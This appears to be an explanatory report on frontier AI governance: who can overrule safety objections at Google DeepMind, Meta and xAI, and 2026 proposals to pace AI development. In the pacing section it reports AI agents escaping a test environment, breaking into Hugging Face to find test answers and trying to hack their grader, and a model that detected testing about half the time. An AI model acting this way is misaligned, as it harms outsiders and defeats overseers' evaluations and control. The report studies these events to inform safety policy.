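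Pichai kept final authority, since Hassabis had also reported to him. But Google lost a laboratory head whose resignation would have been very embarrassing. Pichai could always overrule Hassabis, but publicly overruling a Nobel laureate who had founded the laboratory would have done him more harm than overruling a vice president he had just promoted.

### Who reviews a Gemini release?

DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new models, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Other groups review the products that use them. Google also has an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members, but it only makes recommendations.

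DeepMind had two more bodies in early 2026, before the reorganisation. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks projects against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams working on them. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chaired it. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, led a separate AGI Safety Council.

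If DeepMind's safety staff decided that a new Gemini model gave hackers too much help, they could take the problem to the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Launch Review forum could refuse to approve the model. It is much less clear what would happen if Kavukcuoglu wanted to release it anyway, though the dispute would presumably go to Pichai. The one paragraph on governance in Google's safety framework mentions "escalation procedures" without explaining them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), by a staff member at the research institute GovAI, criticises the framework for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree.

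The framework does provide for informing one outside party. If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims to" share relevant information with the government. But Google decides whether a model meets that description, and the wording does not commit it to sharing the information.

### Google's limits on military use

Google's management both writes and enforces the company's limits on military work. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped its bid for a $10 billion military contract the same year. DeepMind and its founders signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

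GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* (2024) reports that in May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts. Google instead removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles on February 4, 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful purpose. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026), and only Anthropic refused.

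Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent about two months trying to stop the deal and then resigned. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a 25-page alternative he wrote with advice from legal experts. It proposed a seven-seat review body, with two seats for Google Cloud, and contract terms against autonomous weapons without human control. The body could have delayed a contract by at most ten days. Management could have overruled it, but would have had to disclose this in a yearly report to AI staff. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff assess the plan. By Turner's account, they never did, and he learned of the deal from a group chat.

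According to Turner, the contract states only that the military "should not" use the models for certain purposes, which is not binding, and Google cannot veto any use. His account is one-sided, since he left in protest and could not see every negotiation. But he also reports, in Google's favour, that it withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. Such a review can work when a project's purpose is obvious, but it can do little about a contract for "any lawful use", because Google will usually never learn what the military does with the model.

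Hassabis told staff that the principles had not changed, because Google still asks whether the benefits of a project substantially outweigh the harms. Turner rightly objects that this is a different kind of rule. Anyone who knows what the company is doing can check whether it has broken a ban, but a promise to weigh benefits and harms lets management do whatever it decides is worth it.

### Meta

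Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 61% of the votes. Class A shares have one vote each, and Class B shares, nearly all of which he owns, have ten. In 2025 there were roughly 2.2 billion Class A shares, and his roughly 340 million Class B shares gave him 3.4 billion of about 5.6 billion votes. He can therefore elect or remove every director, so if the board dismissed him, he could replace its members with directors who would reinstate him.

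FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, once had a good deal of freedom inside this structure. When Yann LeCun agreed to set it up in 2013, he could stay in New York, keep his university post and publish openly. This freedom depended on Zuckerberg's support, and no legal document protected it. In 2025 Zuckerberg placed FAIR under Meta Superintelligence Labs and had LeCun report to Alexandr Wang. LeCun told the Financial Times, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do," after he left Meta.

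Meta's safety framework lets either Wang or the Director of Alignment and Risk approve a release, so Wang could apparently approve his own unit's model even if the director objected. The director could then appeal only to Zuckerberg, who hired Wang.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form similar to Anthropic's. CNBC later found that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its mission. xAI merged with Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. Musk runs SpaceX and controls a large majority of its votes.

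xAI's safety framework of August 2025 set some unusually precise limits. For example, a model could answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests in xAI's tests. On MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, it had to be dishonest less than half the time. Numbers like these are easier to check than Google's "acceptable" risk, but the second is very lenient. Grok 4.1 met it that November with a rate of 49% in its reasoning mode.

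Events in January 2026 gave a better idea of how xAI treats objections. Users were getting its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, and regulators in several countries began investigating. A source told CNN that Musk had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok. Around the same time, three safety staff, including the head of product safety, announced that they were leaving. They gave no reasons, so their departures do not prove that Musk overruled them. xAI tightened the restrictions only after the public outcry.

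### Who could uphold an objection?

| Laboratory | Who could uphold a safety objection first | Who could overrule them | Who could replace that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The Launch Review forum or Kavukcuoglu | Pichai | Alphabet's board |
| Meta | The Director of Alignment and Risk or Wang | Zuckerberg | Nobody without his votes |
| xAI | Its managers | Musk | Nobody without his votes |

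Google has the most people who could block a decision, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can be fired, unlike Zuckerberg and Musk. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so they could back a board that wanted to stop him, but they have no special duty to do so for safety reasons.

California's SB 53 gives safety staff at all three companies some help. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a company's framework must cover how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, even internally. Large developers must also let staff who work on serious risks report them anonymously, and pass those reports to directors at least once a quarter. A quarterly report could arrive after a launch, and the law does not give anyone inside the company a veto.

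### Is a large parent an advantage?

A rich parent company can keep funding a laboratory through delays. Alphabet's shares fell about 4% on the day of the August reorganisation, but its advertising business kept paying for DeepMind's research while the flagship model, Gemini, was late. The delay shows only that Alphabet could afford to delay a model for safety reasons, since nobody has suggested that safety was the main cause.

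Large companies also have lawyers, security teams and long experience of reviewing products, but this does not guarantee good decisions. In August 2025 Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the guidelines. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Reviewers who work for a company may check that a product follows company policy without asking whether the policy is sound.

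The main disadvantage is that nobody outside management has a duty to put the mission first. Jeff Dean left Google on the day of the reorganisation to start a public benefit corporation. According to Nolan, he told the New York Times that working outside a public company gave his team room to make choices that were not purely in its financial interest. He did not say that Google had stopped him from making such choices.

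After losing his fight for an independent board, Hassabis came to doubt that one would help. Turner quotes him as arguing that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that trust and a seat at the table matter more. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 gives this view some support. But an executive faces the same pressure as a board, and also has shares and colleagues to think about. An independent body can be useful without winning every dispute. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, twice asked for a model to be delayed.

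The US Federal Trade Commission has already imposed something of this kind on Meta, then called Facebook, in a $5 billion privacy settlement in 2019. The settlement required a privacy committee of independent directors, whom Zuckerberg cannot easily remove. The committee has no say over whether an AI model is safe to release, and none of the three companies has announced an equivalent committee with that power.

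## Can competing laboratories slow down?

Competing laboratories can slow down for a few weeks on their own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. A longer slowdown is much harder, because a laboratory that holds back while its rivals continue could lose customers and staff without making anyone safer. By November the leaders of both companies were asking for common limits, though they disagreed about what to limit and whether companies or governments should set the rules.

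### Why nobody wants to slow down first

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for each laboratory, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both laboratories would rather slow down together than race each other. But each scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. In practice, a company that holds back for a week gives its rivals a week to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains. A promise to slow down does not change the scores, since each laboratory would still gain by breaking it. A penalty of more than one point for racing would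 make slowing down the better choice.

The problem is easier to solve if the laboratories are afraid of what a race would produce. Suppose A thinks that racing against a cautious rival is so dangerous that it is worth only 2.5. A now prefers to slow down if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. If p is the chance that B slows down, slowing down is worth 3p + (1 − p) to A on average, while racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Slowing down is better when p is above two-thirds. A would then slow down without the threat of a penalty if it had good evidence that B was slowing down too.

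OpenAI says it is in roughly this position. In November it complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Real laboratories make this choice repeatedly and can slow down by degrees, so they have more options than the table shows.

### The break-in at Hugging Face and the staff petition

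In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could hack, and had made the models less likely to refuse. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they inferred that it might hold the test answers. This incident did the most to start that year's debate about slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises OpenAI's account.

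The agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they had behaved like a fanatical collective. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the group tried to hack the software that graded it. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over enough computers to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is speculative, but the break-in is solid evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, so rules that cover only releases would miss some of the danger.

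On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the means to slow down to exist before anyone needed them, but did not ask anyone to pause. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

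The signatories agreed on little else. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race "deadly" and wrote that nobody would stop unilaterally. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to begin designing the tools themselves before the government got involved. The petition is therefore good evidence that staff at rival companies recognise the problem, but weak evidence that they would accept any particular solution.

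### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI slowed down first. In August it paused its largest training run for a few weeks because its Astra model was so good at hacking, 80,000 Hours reports. The researchers who tested Astra found that it could tell when it was being tested about half the time, and they told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released the model anyway in September. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

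Later in September another OpenAI model escaped from its training environment, and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Both of OpenAI's pauses followed a specific problem and ended while its rivals were still developing their own models.

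OpenAI also began to write "safety cases" before some training runs, explaining why it believes it can safely do a round of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said older safety frameworks had focused mainly on releasing finished models. He was right that this left a gap, since both escapes happened before release.

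Pachocki wrote on September 6 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reports. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become more common until laboratories had shared safety standards. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the non-profit Encode AI, which helped organise the staff petition, agreed about the risks but accused OpenAI of not being transparent. He said its warnings could look like self-interested hype unless it explained specifically why it was concerned, according to Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI*.

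On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic, which had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, would wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a company can improve its rivals' behaviour by example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, a company would lose less by slowing down than the table shows, because caution would help it recruit. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's staying at the front also encourages others to race.

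Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company did not disclose how serious the issues were, so the number is hard to interpret. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

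Critics noticed that the announcement came eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing. Investors could therefore read about it before the listing, which undermines the suspicion that Anthropic hid the delay until it had their money. Part of the November announcement was also not new. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing, so the delay did not affect the products it was selling at the time.

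Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is poor evidence that investors approved of the delay, because an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them.

### Pachocki's limit based on perplexity

On November 22 Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on a first limit to development and stay below it until they can understand and monitor their models much better. He would set the limit using perplexity and other measurements. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which relies on reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less dependable, and he suggested that laboratories could be required to develop a successor to it before passing the limit.

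Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The geometric mean of the two is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives these figures for a sample of the company's own code:

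| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 2.0 | Unknown |

Laboratories usually guard figures like these closely, and no comparable ones are available from other laboratories, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. In 2023 OpenAI published a scaling curve for GPT-4 but left out the amount of computing, so rivals could not use it fully. Now they can see how quickly OpenAI's pretraining is improving from one model to the next. Pachocki acknowledged the competitive disadvantage but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed it. Even if no one adopts his limit, the disclosure is useful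 because outsiders can see an acceleration in pretraining that public benchmarks might not reveal.

Perplexity has a serious weakness as a limit because it measures only pretraining. Reasoning models became much more capable without getting better at predicting text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Pachocki includes other measurements for this reason, but he does not specify which ones or how to weight them.

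Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. If one model divides a passage into 100 tokens and another divides it into 80, a total error of 80 comes to 0.80 per token for the first and 1.00 for the second. Laboratories could correct for this by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead. They would also need to test their models on the same text, and an auditor would have to keep that text secret so that nobody could train on it.

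Deciding where to put the limit is harder. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody has predicted which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI also does not know how low the score can go before only the unpredictable part of the text is left. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability, so a slightly loose limit could allow a very capable model.

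### Altman and Brockman's limit

On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. They argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them acknowledging that interpreting such standards will require some judgement.

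They backed perplexity as part of the measure and said that the first threshold should depend on whether people could still monitor the models. Constantin points out that they did not specify where that threshold should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But a company could sincerely make that promise and still continue for years, because it would decide for itself when control was in danger.

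### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants to limit the speed of development by law. In September he proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November he added that a company that trains a model significantly more capable than earlier ones should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait substantially.

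The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement while people study the new model. Researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exemption for safety and security work. That is at most a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants Congress to require, though he says Anthropic may lengthen it.

| Proposal | What it restricts | When a company could proceed | Who would enforce it |
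|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Models beyond an agreed level of perplexity and other measures | After a concrete advance in monitoring | Companies, through an industry standard |
| Altman and Brockman | How far AI exceeds people's abilities | After showing adequate safeguards | Not specified |
| Amodei | Using a much stronger new model to improve later ones | After 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | Government |
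| Anthropic's current rule | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | After 14 days | Anthropic |

Pachocki had called in September for minimum safety requirements set by law or international agreement, according to Gândul. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common scale. Amodei's list of principles also includes letting the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, so a law could combine his waiting period with a limit on capability. That would work better than either alone, because a waiting period only delays a dangerous model and a fixed limit might miss rapid progress below it.

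An agreement among companies to slow down could conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals from jointly restricting output. Amodei wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Altman says companies can start cooperating without an exemption. He is probably right about sharing test results and publishing standards, but a joint decision to delay products would be much riskier legally.

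### What Google has said and done

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September plan, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

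Anthropic and OpenAI also released new models in November, so Google's releases do not prove that it ignored the call to slow down. Unlike Google, both had paused some training and described the pauses publicly. Google gives up little by publicly supporting the call until it does something similar or accepts a rule that would require it to.

### Could anyone verify a delay?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its training run or will see the run begin. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough and which work counts as safety research. A false statement in its filing could have legal consequences, so the delay is probably real, but rivals deciding whether to match it would need stronger evidence.

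An auditor could supply some of that evidence. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company send an auditor a hash of each new version of a model. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. For a fixed number of days, the company could use that version only for safety testing. It could continue training the model during the wait, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

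A hash proves that a particular version existed by a certain date, but not that the company registered every version or observed the waiting period. The auditor would also need to see records of what the company's computers were doing. Embedded evaluators could check those records if they had enough access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised employee-like access, but thezvi argues that the access they have given so far falls short.

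### Would rivals and China keep going?

Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay could therefore erase much of a company's lead over an American rival while leaving the country's lead over China mostly intact. This is a good reason to apply the same rule to every American laboratory.

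It is less clear that the government wants such a rule. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call with the words "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times described the call as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The White House took steps that month to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, but a hotline would not commit either country to limiting development.

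Amodei proposes slowing China as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and strengthening protection against theft and unauthorised distillation. These measures could lengthen the American lead and make a domestic slowdown safer. They could also make China less willing to join a mutual slowdown, and any agreement would still need a way to detect secret violations.

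### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, argues that only rich laboratories can afford the lawyers such rules require, and that these laboratories will therefore write the rules to keep others out. The danger is real if a law covers small developers. Anthropic's June proposal would apply only to companies that train very large models and either earn or spend large sums on AI, which would exempt most start-ups until they grew.

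The effect on competition depends on the type of rule. A shared limit on capability would hurt the leaders most, because they would have to stop while others caught up. A waiting period would leave the ranking largely unchanged. Rules that require expensive audits would favour companies that already have large compliance departments, unless the government paid for some of the work.

Le Pogam's stronger point is that Amodei says too little about who would supervise the regulator. A government that can block a model for safety reasons could also use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this concern plausible. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak,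 but prefers them to leaving the decision to companies. The power would be harder to abuse if the regulator had to publish its reasons and companies could get a quick appeal in court.

### How much time would a delay buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where Lifland works, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's delay. The group estimated that delaying the pretraining run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. Staff can still improve existing models and develop better training methods, which the delayed run can then use. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

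Amodei's description of six weeks as substantial is consistent with this, because he was comparing the delay with the gap between competitors. A company can lose ground to a rival without much changing when anyone builds a dangerous model. The security work may be worth doing even if that date hardly moves, because it is easier to protect a model's weights before they exist than after someone has stolen them.

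The same forecasters estimate that waiting periods would slow progress more. A 14-day wait after every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. Office automation, the later milestone, is delayed longer because delays accumulate as each model helps to build the next. All these figures are medians from very wide ranges.

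Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. One reason they give for the fairly short delay is that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the one they were waiting for.

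Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, his proposed wait would provide less than half a year, so an agency would have to make it much longer or combine it with other limits. He thinks American laboratories lead China by six to twelve months. Unless export controls lengthen that lead, the United States could not take an extra year or two without falling behind or persuading China to slow down too.

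Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious, then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown that includes China. He wants a slowdown because he expects that learning to align superintelligence will take many years. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and believes that companies can build AI safely if they take more care.
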